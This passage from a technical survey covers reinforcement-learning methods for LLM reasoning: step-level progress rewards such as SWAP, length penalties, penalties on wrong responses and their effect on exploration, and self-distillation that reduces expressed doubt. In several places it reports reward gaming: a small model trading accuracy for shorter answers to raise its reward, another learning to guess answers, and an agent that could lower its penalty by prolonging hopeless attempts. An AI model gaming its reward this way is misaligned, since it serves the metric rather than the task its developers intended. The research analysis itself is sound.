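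After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 1.5 points higher with this progress reward than with GRPO. With the same number of generated tokens, it scored 14.3 points lower, because the GRPO run had completed 584 updates and the progress-reward run only 50. At equal training time, it scored 7.8 points lower. Using one continuation per cut reduced the deficit to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal training time.

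This agrees with the argument about provers, since Singh and colleagues measured progress with the model's own continuations. But the result doesn't settle the question for MRT. Most solutions were no longer than 380 or 768 tokens, which leaves little room for dead ends, and the comparison didn't count tokens that a more concise model might save after training.

### Reading progress from the known answer

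Another measure takes much less compute because it needs no continuations. At the end of each step, the method appends the correct answer and measures the probability that the model assigns to it. *GRPO-VPS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds the change in this probability to GRPO's advantage, so a step that lowers it gets less credit. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 41.0% with GRPO to 43.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 51.2% to 52.3% for a 7-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2024, however, the smaller model fell from 18.3% to 15.0%. Training on the change in probability alone gave 50.1% on MATH, compared with 68.8% for training on outcomes alone, so the measure works only as a supplement to outcome rewards.

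SWAP (Step-wise Adaptive Penalization) uses a similar measure to decide which parts of a long trace to shorten. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It divides the trace into steps of about 350 tokens. The score ℓₖ after step k is the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens at that point. A step earns a progress reward only if it takes the score above every earlier score:

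Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − highest earlier score)

SWAP then compares the length L of the response with a target, the median length of the correct responses to the same problem. A longer response receives a total penalty of

P = λ × (L − target) ÷ target

where λ sets the strength. SWAP shares out this penalty according to each step's gain, gₖ = ℓₖ − ℓₖ₋₁. The share is proportional to e^(−gₖ/τ), so steps with low gains carry most of it, and a lower temperature τ makes the division more unequal.

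Suppose a trace has four steps and τ is 1. The score starts at −3 and is −2, −4, −2 and −0.5 after the four steps. These five scores correspond to probabilities per answer token of 5%, 14%, 2%, 14% and 61%.

| Step | Score afterwards | Gain | Progress reward | Share of the length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Useful start | −2 | +1 | 1 | 4.5% |
| 2. Dead end | −4 | −2 | 0 | 91.0% |
| 3. Recovery | −2 | +2 | 0 | 1.7% |
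| 4. Solution | −0.5 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7% |

The dead end receives about 91% of the penalty, because its weight is e² ≈ 7.39 out of a total of 8.12. The recovery has the largest gain of the four steps but receives no progress reward, since it only brings the score back to where it was after step 1. This prevents the model from collecting rewards by lowering the score and then restoring it. It also gives a successful recovery the same progress reward as a step that leaves the score unchanged. GRPO-VPS would instead credit the recovery with the amount the dead end lost, about 0.12 in probability if the answer is a single token.

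### What softens the penalty

SWAP applies its step rewards only to correct rollouts. In a failed rollout, every token gets the ordinary negative advantage, with no extra penalty for dead ends. A correct rollout gets no length penalty if its length is at or below the median for correct rollouts. Hard problems usually need longer solutions, so this threshold is usually higher for them.

But using the median also means that longer correct rollouts keep being penalised, however short they all become. About half are always above the median, unless many have the same length. A trace that needed two dead ends to find the answer can be penalised just because other rollouts started with a better approach.

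SWAP normalises the step rewards across the group's correct rollouts, then credits each token with the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps. It rescales this sum and gives it a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the outcome advantage.

Suppose the four-step trace is 50% longer than the target, its steps are equally long, λ is 1, and its step rewards have the same mean and spread as those of the group's other correct rollouts. The step rewards then add 0 to the useful start, −0.30 to the dead end, +0.30 to the recovery and +0.61 to the solution. The recovery gets positive credit because the solution comes after it, but the useful start gets none because its sum also includes the dead end.

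If half of the group's rollouts are correct, the outcome advantage is +1, so the dead end's total is +0.70 and training still makes it more likely. The total becomes negative only when the model solves the problem more than about 92% of the time. Under these assumptions, SWAP discourages dead ends mostly on problems the model almost always solves, much like the penalty that He and colleagues scaled by the share of correct rollouts.

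### Accuracy and length under SWAP

On six tests of mathematics, science and programming, SWAP shortened the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by 56.3% and raised its average accuracy by 4.3 points, to 46.5%. The 7-billion-parameter version became 50% shorter and 1.7 points more accurate. Li and colleagues also trained the smaller model with parts of the method removed or changed:

| Reward | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
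|---|---|---|
| Outcome, with a length penalty on the whole response | 42.6% | 5,146 |
| Outcome and progress, no length penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| Outcome and progress, penalty shared equally | 46.3% | 5,499 |
| Outcome and progress, penalty shared by gain (SWAP) | 46.5% | 4,367 |

The progress reward seems to account for most of the accuracy. Concentrating the penalty on low-gain steps adds only 0.2 points over sharing it equally, but it saves another fifth of the tokens. On AIME 2025, equal sharing scored 25.4% and SWAP scored 23.3%, the same as the model before training. The test is small, so the difference may be noise.

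Some of the improvement over the original models comes from reinforcement learning in general. On Qwen3-14B, plain GRPO raised average accuracy on five tests from 75.9% to 77.4%, and SWAP reached 77.6%. SWAP's responses were 38% shorter than GRPO's, so at this model size SWAP's advantage over GRPO was almost entirely its shorter responses.

### What the measure misses

SWAP's score measures how likely the model is to give the right answer now, but the value of a step depends on whether the model will find the answer later. Suppose one of three methods solves a problem and the model is equally likely to try each. Ruling out a wrong one raises its chance of choosing correctly next from one third to one half. But the model still can't give the answer, so the score may not change, and SWAP would treat the work as wasted.

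An experiment in the same paper suggests that this happens. Li and colleagues sampled 16 continuations before and after individual steps in 570 correct traces. When the model's chance of success was below 25%, high-scoring steps raised it by 29 points and low-scoring steps by 14. Between 25% and 50%, the figures were 28 and 11 points. Low-scoring steps added nothing only when the chance was between 50% and 75%. The score therefore ranks steps sensibly but underrates some useful steps on hard problems.

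Selecting correct traces inflates those gains. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, prove that among traces that end correctly, the average chance of success can't fall from one token to the next, so even a step with no effect could appear to help. However, deleting steps gives a similar ranking. Removing a high-scoring step late in the trace and sampling a new continuation lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 5.5 for a random step and 1.3 for a low-scoring one.

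The theorem describes an average, and individual traces are much less orderly. Bachmann and colleagues estimated the chance of success at points along correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems, using 128 continuations from each point. For the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, only 36% of the traces improved steadily, and 18% contained a sharp drop, often from an approach that looked promising and led nowhere. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 15% and 41%. A signed progress reward would penalise those drops even though the models recovered from all of them.

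A progress reward can also credit lucky guesses. In 20% of the correct solutions by Qwen2.5-1.5B, the chance of success stayed near zero until a late jump, which Bachmann and colleagues attribute almost entirely to such guesses. The reward would also give little credit for checking an answer the model has already found, because a check can seldom raise the chance of success much further. Kang and colleagues found that these checks add a few points of accuracy, and SWAP treats most of them as low-gain text.

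SWAP also requires a known answer in a fixed form. An outcome reward's requirement is easier to meet, since it needs only a program that can recognise a right answer. In the 24 puzzle, a checker accepts 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) however the model writes it, while the log-probability is calculated for one particular string. For programming tasks, Li and colleagues use substitutes such as the expected output or the function's signature. They treat open-ended tasks without a clear answer as outside the method's scope.

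### Penalising length without measuring progress

Developers have good reason to want some control over the length of reasoning traces. *Ring-Zero* (2026), on training a trillion-parameter model, describes "length inertia", in which the model's responses kept growing even on simple problems it already solved at the first try. Most methods for shortening traces, however, don't look at individual steps.

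The simplest remedy ranks correct answers by length and gives shorter ones a higher reward. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes this form to Arora and Zanette. Qu and colleagues compared MRT with a penalty modelled on Arora and Zanette's. The penalty lowered average accuracy by 3.7 points, and accuracy on AIME 2025 by 6.4.

With a harsher penalty, a model can earn more reward by giving shorter answers that are more often wrong. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a run in which Llama-3.2-1B received 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 for every token. On the school-level test GSM8K, its responses shrank from 78 tokens to 29 and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. At those averages, the expected reward rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the penalty fell by more than the accuracy did.

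*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found the same trade-off with two kinds of length penalty. Stronger penalties shortened responses faster but lost more accuracy per token saved. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) disagree that the penalty itself is at fault. They simply cut off responses at a length limit and changed other parts of the training, including how they normalised rewards and selected problems. Responses became over 70% shorter, and accuracy was higher than with earlier shortening methods. Some of the damage blamed on length penalties may therefore come from other parts of the training.

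Several methods from 2026 weaken the penalty on hard problems. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the penalty on a correct rollout is proportional to sᵞ, where s is the share of rollouts that solve the problem. With γ = 1, the penalty for a problem solved 10% of the time is a ninth of that for one solved 90% of the time. *PACE* (2026) reduces the penalty towards zero as the success rate approaches zero, so that the model does not learn to give up sooner when every rollout fails. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) goes further and lengthens responses to hard problems.

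*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a released model, was trained with a token budget and a penalty that grows with the success rate. Across three stages of training, accuracy on the programming test LiveCodeBench rose from 65.5% to 72.1%, while the average response fell from 20,515 tokens to 11,808. The training also changed in other ways between stages, so these figures don't isolate the penalty's effect.

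Difficulty is only a rough guide to how many tokens to allow, however. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the usual rule of allowing more for harder problems doesn't match where extra length improves accuracy. Rewarding Qwen3-4B for short responses at first shortened them without reducing accuracy. Later the average length rose again, mainly because wrong responses grew longer.

Few tests use problems harder than those in training. The Llama run in *Selective Latent Thinking* included one, GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into school-level problems:

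| Test | Before the length penalty | After 50 training steps | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 97.8% | 83.9% | 14% |
| SVAMP | 64.3% | 54.3% | 16% |
| GSM8K | 53.9% | 35.6% | 34% |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% | 8.1% | 47% |

The model lost the largest share of its accuracy on the hardest problems, but it was very small and the penalty was severe. *Implicit Compression Regularization* also found that stronger penalties reduced accuracy on competition problems not used in training.

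SWAP has no comparable test. Its training problems included AIME and olympiad questions, so AIME 2024 and 2025 are new problems of a familiar difficulty. Its science and programming tests cover unfamiliar subjects. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on both, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved on science but fell from 31.5% to 30.9% on programming. When Li and colleagues raised the weight of the step rewards above about 0.4, accuracy fell most on the two AIME tests.

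## What punishing errors does to exploration

Length penalties can teach a model to search less, and error penalties might too, because a model that tries fewer things makes fewer mistakes. The effect of an error penalty depends on what it covers. GRPO penalises whole failed responses, while methods such as VPPO penalise a wrong step and what follows it. A model can also lose a correct approach that was never penalised, because training rewards more common solutions more often.

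### How an update moves probability

A language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Rewarding a sampled token that had probability p raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. A penalty lowers the sampled token's logit and raises the others, in the same proportions.

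Suppose a model chooses among four approaches to a problem, and each choice is a single token. The table shows the probabilities after one deliberately large update.

| Update | Approach 1 | Approach 2 | Approach 3 | Approach 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 1.65 bits |
| Reward approach 1 | 67% | 18% | 11% | 4% | 1.36 bits |
| Penalise approach 1 | 32% | 43% | 19% | 6% | 1.73 bits |
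| Reward approach 4 | 39% | 28% | 16% | 16% | 1.90 bits |
| Penalise approach 4 | 58% | 28% | 12% | 1% | 1.43 bits |

Penalising an approach spreads the model's choices if the approach is common, but concentrates them if it is rare. Rewarding a common approach takes probability from the others, even if they also work. A penalty on a whole response applies this kind of update at every token, while a step penalty applies it only at the tokens in that step.

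### Training on failures alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two halves of the usual update separately, with one version of training that used only correct responses and made them more likely, and another that used only wrong responses and made them less likely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and compared the results with PPO and GRPO.

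The table shows pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct responses only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with successes weighted at 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

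Penalising wrong responses gave almost the same single-try accuracy as GRPO and kept the original model's pass@256 on MATH. Rewarding correct responses improved single-try accuracy but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. The AIME figures show the same pattern, but the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is only two problems out of 30.

Zhu and colleagues explain this with the logit calculation above. A penalty moves probability to alternatives that the model already rates as plausible. It hardly changes a token whose probability p is close to 1, because the factor 1 − p is then close to zero, so the model keeps ordinary grammar and routine algebra even when they appear in failed responses. The updates also stop once the model no longer fails a problem. Rewarding correct responses has no such limit and keeps pushing the probability of the sampled solution towards 1.

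In the same example, penalising approach 1 raised approach 4 only from 5% to 6%. Penalties work best when a good alternative is already likely, which probably helps to explain the Qwen3-4B results. Zhu and colleagues ran that model with its thinking mode switched off. Training on failures alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with thinking switched on, while training on successes alone brought no improvement. The penalties seem to have moved the model to a better way of working that it already had.

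Performance also declined noticeably after hundreds of updates when the model trained on failures alone. The version that kept a small reward for success did not have this problem.

### A less favourable result on other models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the split between successes and failures on three models and compared it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains on both. Their results on variety agree with those of Zhu and colleagues. Training on successes alone quickly lowered entropy and shortened responses, while training on failures alone kept entropy higher and lengthened them.

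They disagree that training on failures alone is enough. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models in the earlier study, it only matched DAPO's pass@32. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on only successes or only failures damaged reasoning, and the damage grew with training. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working through the problem when trained on successes alone. With failures alone, its reward fluctuated and it eventually produced garbled text.

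The garbled text shows a weakness in the gradient argument. If training keeps taking probability away from likely tokens and never rewards a good response, some of that probability goes to irrelevant tokens. The garbled text also makes it hard to interpret one of the paper's measures of exploration, the number of short word sequences that had not appeared in earlier rollouts. Training on failures produced the most of these sequences, but nonsense would also increase the count.

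Another of their experiments closely fits the table of four approaches. They multiplied the credit on the most or least probable 20% of tokens, separately for correct and wrong responses. Stronger penalties on probable tokens raised entropy, while stronger penalties on improbable tokens lowered it. Stronger rewards had the opposite effects. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their best balance gave successes half the weight of failures. Zhu and colleagues used a tenth, so both studies favour weighting failures more heavily while still rewarding successes.

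### How common solutions crowd out rare ones

Because GRPO gives every correct response in a group the same advantage, a correct approach that appears seven times gets seven times the total credit of one that appears once. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, work out the consequence in a simplified model with one logit per approach. If two correct approaches appear n and n′ times, one update changes the logarithm of the odds between them by

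η × A⁺ × (n − n′)

where η is the step size and A⁺ is the advantage of a correct response. Suppose eight of 16 rollouts are correct, seven by a common method and one by a rare method. A⁺ is then 1, and with η = 0.1 the odds between the two methods grow from 7 to 1 to about 13 to 1. The next group will probably contain the rare method even less often. A correct method with a probability of 2% is missing from 72% of groups of 16, and in those groups it earns nothing.

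Reducing the penalty for errors would not fix this, because the rare method loses probability to other correct answers. Something similar may have happened to Qin and colleagues' direct Countdown model, whose samples became nearly the same after GRPO training.

A common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over more tokens. Jin and colleagues show why this can go wrong. The entropy of a model's responses has three parts:

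H = H(success) + p × H(correct responses) + (1 − p) × H(failed responses)

Here p is the probability of success, and H(success) is the uncertainty about whether a response will succeed. In the paper's example, two models each have two correct approaches and two wrong ones. The first uses the correct approaches 49% and 1% of the time, and the wrong ones 25% each. The second uses the correct approaches 25% of the time each, and the wrong ones 49% and 1%. Both models succeed half the time and have an entropy of 1.57 bits, but only the second regularly uses both correct approaches.

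The bonus raises the logit of any token that is less likely than a threshold set by the current entropy. In the four-approach example, it would make approach 1 less likely and the other three more likely, whether or not they work. If approach 1 is the only one that works, the bonus makes failure more likely.

Jin and colleagues' alternative, ExPPO, changes the size of each response's advantage but keeps its sign:

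new advantage = A + λ × |A| × g × u

The score u runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the response's text is less likely, per token, than the group's average. The value g is the share of the group that failed for these unusual responses, and the share that succeeded for common ones. With λ = 0.2 and a quarter of the group correct, an unusual response can get up to 15% more credit if it succeeds, or up to 15% less penalty if it fails. A final rescaling keeps the group's total credit about the same. On hard problems, the method therefore penalizes failed attempts somewhat less when they look different from the rest.

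A response can be unlikely because of odd wording, even if its approach is common. Jin and colleagues therefore tested the models on 64 coin puzzles, where each combination of coins that makes the target counts as a distinct answer. Each model produced 128 responses per puzzle.

| Model and training | Correct responses | Distinct correct answers per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 6.5% | 1.75 |
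| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO with entropy bonus | 9.7% | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ExPPO | 33.5% | 4.17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | 98.4% | 5.42 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO with entropy bonus | 0.02% | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ExPPO | 97.7% | 6.02 |

The gain on Qwen2.5-7B is hard to interpret, because a model with five times as many correct responses has more chances to find different ones. The Qwen3-0.6B comparison is easier to interpret because accuracy was almost equal, and ExPPO found about 11% more distinct answers. The entropy bonus ruined that model on this task but did no such damage when Jin and colleagues trained a different model on code, so its effect depends heavily on the setting.

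On four mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B initially solved 44.9% of problems at least once in 4 to 16 tries. Training with GRPO lowered that share to 38.1%, while training with ExPPO left it about the same, at 46.1%. These figures come from one trained model per method, although ExPPO also outperformed three related methods on Phi-3.5-mini, with three training runs for each method.

### Fewer approaches, more backtracking

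A model whose reasoning is less varied might also be worse at leaving a dead end, because it has fewer alternatives to try. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested both variety and the ability to leave dead ends. It compared distilled models, which had imitated worked solutions or reasoning traces, with models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer and its format.

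For mathematics, the researchers collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME problems and merged steps with the same meaning into trees, so that each fork marked a real difference in reasoning. They then took 200 partial solutions and sampled 128 continuations of each. A language model judged which continuations meant the same thing, and two of the researchers checked 100 of its judgements and found five errors. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B produced 2.3 fewer distinct continuations on average than the distilled model it started from, and Gemma-3-12B produced 8 fewer.

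Backtracking was easier to measure in mazes, because a program can identify every legal move and dead end. At 2,500 dead ends, Saha and colleagues measured the probability that each model would reverse its last move. It rose from 0.7% to 15.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 6.5% to 16.9% for SmolLM3-3B. The models therefore got better at backtracking while becoming less varied.

They still backtracked rarely. At 1,824 of the dead ends, Qwen3-8B assigned the return move zero probability, down from 2,422. The distilled maze models also rarely backtracked to begin with, because they had imitated 30,000 program-written solutions that presumably went straight to the exit. Wei and Kim's theory predicts that such training teaches little about turning back. A model distilled from traces full of backtracking might gain less from reinforcement learning.

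Saha and colleagues also changed how Qwen3-8B chose its moves in 500 mazes:

| Rule for choosing moves | Distilled model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Moves into walls blocked | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| Steered away from the shortest path | 3.8% | 4.6% |

Most of the distilled model's failures came from trying to walk through walls. With those moves blocked, it solved far more mazes than the model trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had taught that model to avoid walls more often, but it had also lowered the probability of legal routes that would have worked.

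Mathematical traces have no exact equivalent of a maze's dead end, so Saha and colleagues took a partial solution, added a distracting step from a different problem, and let the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer stayed correct.

| Model | Distilled | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.0% | 13.2% |
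| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.7% | 81.8% |

A generally more accurate model would do better here even if it recovered no more often. For Gemma, accuracy without the distraction was 23.6% before reinforcement learning and 26.4% after it. With the distraction, the distilled model kept about 38% of its correct answers, compared with 50% after reinforcement learning, so recovery itself seems to have improved. The large gain for Qwen2.5-32B is less informative, because its two versions were trained separately rather than by adding reinforcement learning to the distilled model. Ignoring a stray line about another problem is also easier than recognising that one's own approach has failed.

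### Recovering from a planted error

Longer traces give a model more chances to notice a mistake, so better recovery might come from length alone. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) looked for the direction in which a small change to Qwen3-0.6B's weights altered its responses most, before any reinforcement learning. They needed only the model's own responses to find it, not answers or rewards. Shifting the weights in that direction made responses about four times as long and raised accuracy on MATH from 45.5% to 59.6%. The shifted model reasoned at length but had learned nothing from rewards, although they chose the size of the shift to match one that GRPO had produced.

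They then prepared 193 partial solutions and changed one digit in the last step of each. The original model recovered and reached the right answer in 8.8% of continuations. The lengthened model did so in 17.9%, but doubling the shift lowered recovery to 7.3%. After 100 steps of GRPO, recovery ranged from 42.9% to 52.6% across three training runs.

Higher general accuracy doesn't explain all of this, because in two of the runs GRPO also reduced the gap between solving from a clean start and solving from a corrupted one, by 18 to 22 points compared with the best lengthened model. Only 0.9% to 3.3% of the model's recoveries contained an explicit restart, and about half mentioned the altered digit within the first 500 characters, so the model wasn't simply starting again.

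This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, who found little improvement in self-correction, but they counted only corrections to a candidate answer. Lin and colleagues planted errors before the model had given an answer. If a model repaired its working at that stage, Kang and colleagues would have recorded a better first answer rather than a correction. The planted errors were also easy to find, since each was a single digit in the line the model had just read. Abandoning an unproductive method is a different skill, which Lin and colleagues' test doesn't measure.

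Lin and colleagues also checked whether training increased the number of problems the model could solve at all. With thinking off, GRPO appeared to raise pass@256 on the harder MATH problems from 89.6% to 92.8%. But with thinking on, the original model already reached 92.8%, and the trained model scored 93.2%. Pass@1 rose from 61.4% to 68.6%. In this case, reinforcement learning made success more reliable without clearly changing the range of problems the model could solve.

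### Why outcome rewards can lengthen traces

Amrith Setlur and Aviral Kumar argue that outcome rewards lengthen traces by favouring chains in which a model tries something, checks it and revises it. The related work *e3* (2025) links learning to explore with using more computation at test time.

Suppose a model gets each attempt right 30% of the time, recognises every right answer and 80% of wrong ones, and tries again whenever it notices an error. It succeeds 30% of the time with one attempt, 47% with up to two, and 56% with up to three. If it never notices a wrong answer, it always stops after the first attempt and stays at 30%. An outcome reward should therefore encourage longer chains only if the model can check its work better than chance.

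Penalties can also make responses longer. When a response ends in a wrong answer, the penalty also falls on the token that ended it, which makes the model more likely to continue next time. This may partly explain why training on failures alone lengthened responses in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

Evidence from Lin and colleagues complicates the argument. Among responses to the same problem, longer ones were slightly less likely to be correct on average, yet GRPO still made responses longer. They attribute this to the model being unusually sensitive to one kind of lengthening, which adds more working before the answer. That kind raises accuracy, and its effect on the weights outweighs that of the other differences between long and short responses. When they instead lengthened responses by suppressing the token that ends them, most of the extra text came after the first answer, and accuracy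 didn't improve.

Outcome rewards don't always make responses longer. When the model was told to answer directly in at most 32 tokens, GRPO cut its average response from 28.8 tokens to 8. In the main experiment, length levelled off after about 20 steps, while accuracy in one run rose another 7.9 points by step 100. Chaining attempts may explain part of the early growth, but the model later improved by using a similar number of tokens more effectively.

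### Penalising steps instead of responses

In *PGPO*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to credit the useful steps in failed runs. Their agents carry out household tasks in a text-based world. In one example, the agent has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. In two runs that both fail later, the agent stands in front of the closed cabinet. It opens the cabinet in one run, which is useful, but in the other it tries to go to the cabinet even though it is already there. An existing method compares actions taken from the same position, but it scores each action by the outcome of its own run, so both actions get the same negative credit.

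Penalising failure more heavily doesn't solve this. If failures received a reward of −10 instead of 0, GRPO's advantages would stay the same, because its normalisation removes the change. In a method that discounts rewards by 5% per step, the penalty would be −3.6 for an action 20 steps before the end and −7.7 for one five steps before it. The credit for actions in failed runs would then depend only on how long the run continued afterwards, so the agent could reduce its penalty by prolonging a hopeless attempt.

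Zheng and colleagues instead estimate the value of each position by averaging the results of all runs that pass through it. An action's extra credit depends on the change in this value. If runs succeed 40% of the time from the closed cabinet and 60% once it is open, opening it earns positive credit even in a run that fails. The method gives this credit more weight on tasks that the agent usually fails. But if every run fails with a reward of 0, all positions have a value of 0 and the agent learns nothing from those runs.

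For a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, the extra credit raised success from 89.7% to 93.0% on familiar tasks and from 83.7% to 88.7% on unfamiliar ones. A competing method did slightly better on the unfamiliar tasks, at 90.2%. The approach relies on different runs reaching exactly the same position, which is common in a small text-based world, but two reasoning traces seldom contain the same text up to a given point.

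These experiments therefore say more about penalties on whole responses than about penalties on steps:

| Study | What training penalised | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Whole wrong responses, with or without rewards for correct ones | Entropy and pass@k |
| Tang and colleagues | The same, with extra weight on tokens chosen by probability or entropy | Entropy, length and pass@32 |
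| Jin and colleagues | Whole wrong responses, less strongly if unusual | Distinct correct answers and success within k tries |
| Saha and colleagues | Whole wrong responses | Distinct approaches and backtracking |
| Lin and colleagues | Whole wrong responses | Recovery from planted errors |
| Zheng and colleagues | Actions that led to less promising positions, as well as failed runs | Task success |

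None of these studies changes only the penalty on wrong reasoning steps and then measures exploration. VPPO comes closer, and Liu and colleagues report that it improves pass@k, but it also rewards good prefixes, so the gains can't be attributed to the penalty. When He and colleagues removed the step rewards from correct rollouts, they compared only accuracy.

The effect of a step penalty probably depends on where the error occurs. In the 24 puzzle, a penalty on the 25 in 8 × 3 = 25 moves probability mostly to 24. That lowers entropy, but the model loses no useful approach. A penalty on the decision to multiply 8 by 3 moves probability to other openings, including 8 ÷ 3. A penalty on everything after the first error, like VPPO's, can also discourage the model from recovering. A direct test would keep the rewards for correct answers fixed, apply each of these penalties separately, and count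 distinct approaches and successful returns from dead ends.

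## What happens to visible uncertainty

Training can discourage exploration even if it never penalises errors. In self-distillation, a model learns to write as it would if given the solution, when there is little need to test ideas or express doubt. This sometimes lowers accuracy, and people who read the traces see less of where the model was unsure.

### Scoring each token with the solution in view

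Self-distillation uses one model in two roles. The student sees only the problem and writes a response. The teacher is a copy of the same model that also has the solution in its context. It writes nothing, but at each point in the student's response it gives a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are:

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_T(· | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

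Here π is the student, π_T the teacher, x the problem and c the extra context, which can be a solution or feedback such as a program's error message. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the student's and teacher's predictions agree. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) points out that the gradient of this loss is a policy gradient with a separate advantage for each token. Before subtracting a baseline, a token's credit is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's.

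*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a widely used version, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In the paper's example, Qwen3-8B writes a program that loses the order of some elements because it stores them in a set. GRPO would give every token in that attempt the same negative advantage. The SDPO teacher is given feedback on the attempt but no correct program. It still identifies the mistake, giving the set a lower probability and favoring a dictionary, which keeps the order.

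This kind of credit works well when the student abandons a useful step, a dead end that most other methods handle badly. Suppose the student has computed 8 ÷ 3 = 2⅔ in the 24 puzzle. It is 40% likely to write "Hmm" and give up on fractions, and 10% likely to subtract the result from 3. The teacher's context contains the solution, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), so its probabilities might be 4% and 80%. The credit is log(0.04 ÷ 0.40) = −2.3 for "Hmm" and log(0.80 ÷ 0.10) = +2.1 for the subtraction, so training discourages giving up without discouraging the division.

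But the teacher also gives a low probability to trying 8 + 8 + 3 + 3, however reasonable that is for a model without the solution. Checking has the same problem. Suppose the student has written a formula that is right half the time, and nothing in its context shows which case it is in. If checking improves its chance of success, an outcome reward will encourage it to check every time. The teacher can compare the formula with the solution, so it might check 1% of the time when the formula is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The student has to use one probability for both cases, and the loss is lowest at about 11%:

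√(0.01 × 0.60) ÷ [√(0.01 × 0.60) + √(0.99 × 0.40)] ≈ 0.11

A student that used to check 20% of the time would learn to check less, because the teacher relies on information the student doesn't have.

### Counting doubt

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's expressed uncertainty changes when it can see a solution. They counted occurrences of ten words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check".

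To support this choice, they had GPT-5 extract more than 99,000 expressions of doubt from 9,600 traces by eight models. Depending on the model family, the ten words account for 75% to 93% of the occurrences of the 15 most common expressions. The list omits phrases such as "I think" and "make sure", and some of the counted uses express no doubt, such as an instruction to check a value.

They then gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems that it had solved in one to four of eight tries. The table shows the model's average responses with different material in its context. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

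| What the model sees besides the problem | Accuracy | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A written solution without its trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When the model was given the full solution, doubt words fell from 182.5 to 8.8 per response. Much of the drop came from responses being seven times shorter, but doubt words per 1,000 tokens also fell by two thirds.

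Kim and colleagues conclude that more informative contexts produce more confident writing. But knowing the answer doesn't seem to be enough to remove the doubt. In the second row, the model had a written solution in its context, which normally states the answer, yet it expressed nearly as much doubt as before and still got 22% of the problems wrong. Most of the doubt disappeared only when the model had a complete line of reasoning to follow.

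### Training on confident traces

Kim and colleagues tested whether the confident style does any harm by fine-tuning the same model on two sets of its own responses. Each set had 800 responses with correct answers. The model wrote one set unaided, at about 12,000 tokens per response, and the other while it could see the full solution, at about 2,000.

| Test | Before training | After unaided responses | After solution-guided responses |
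|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
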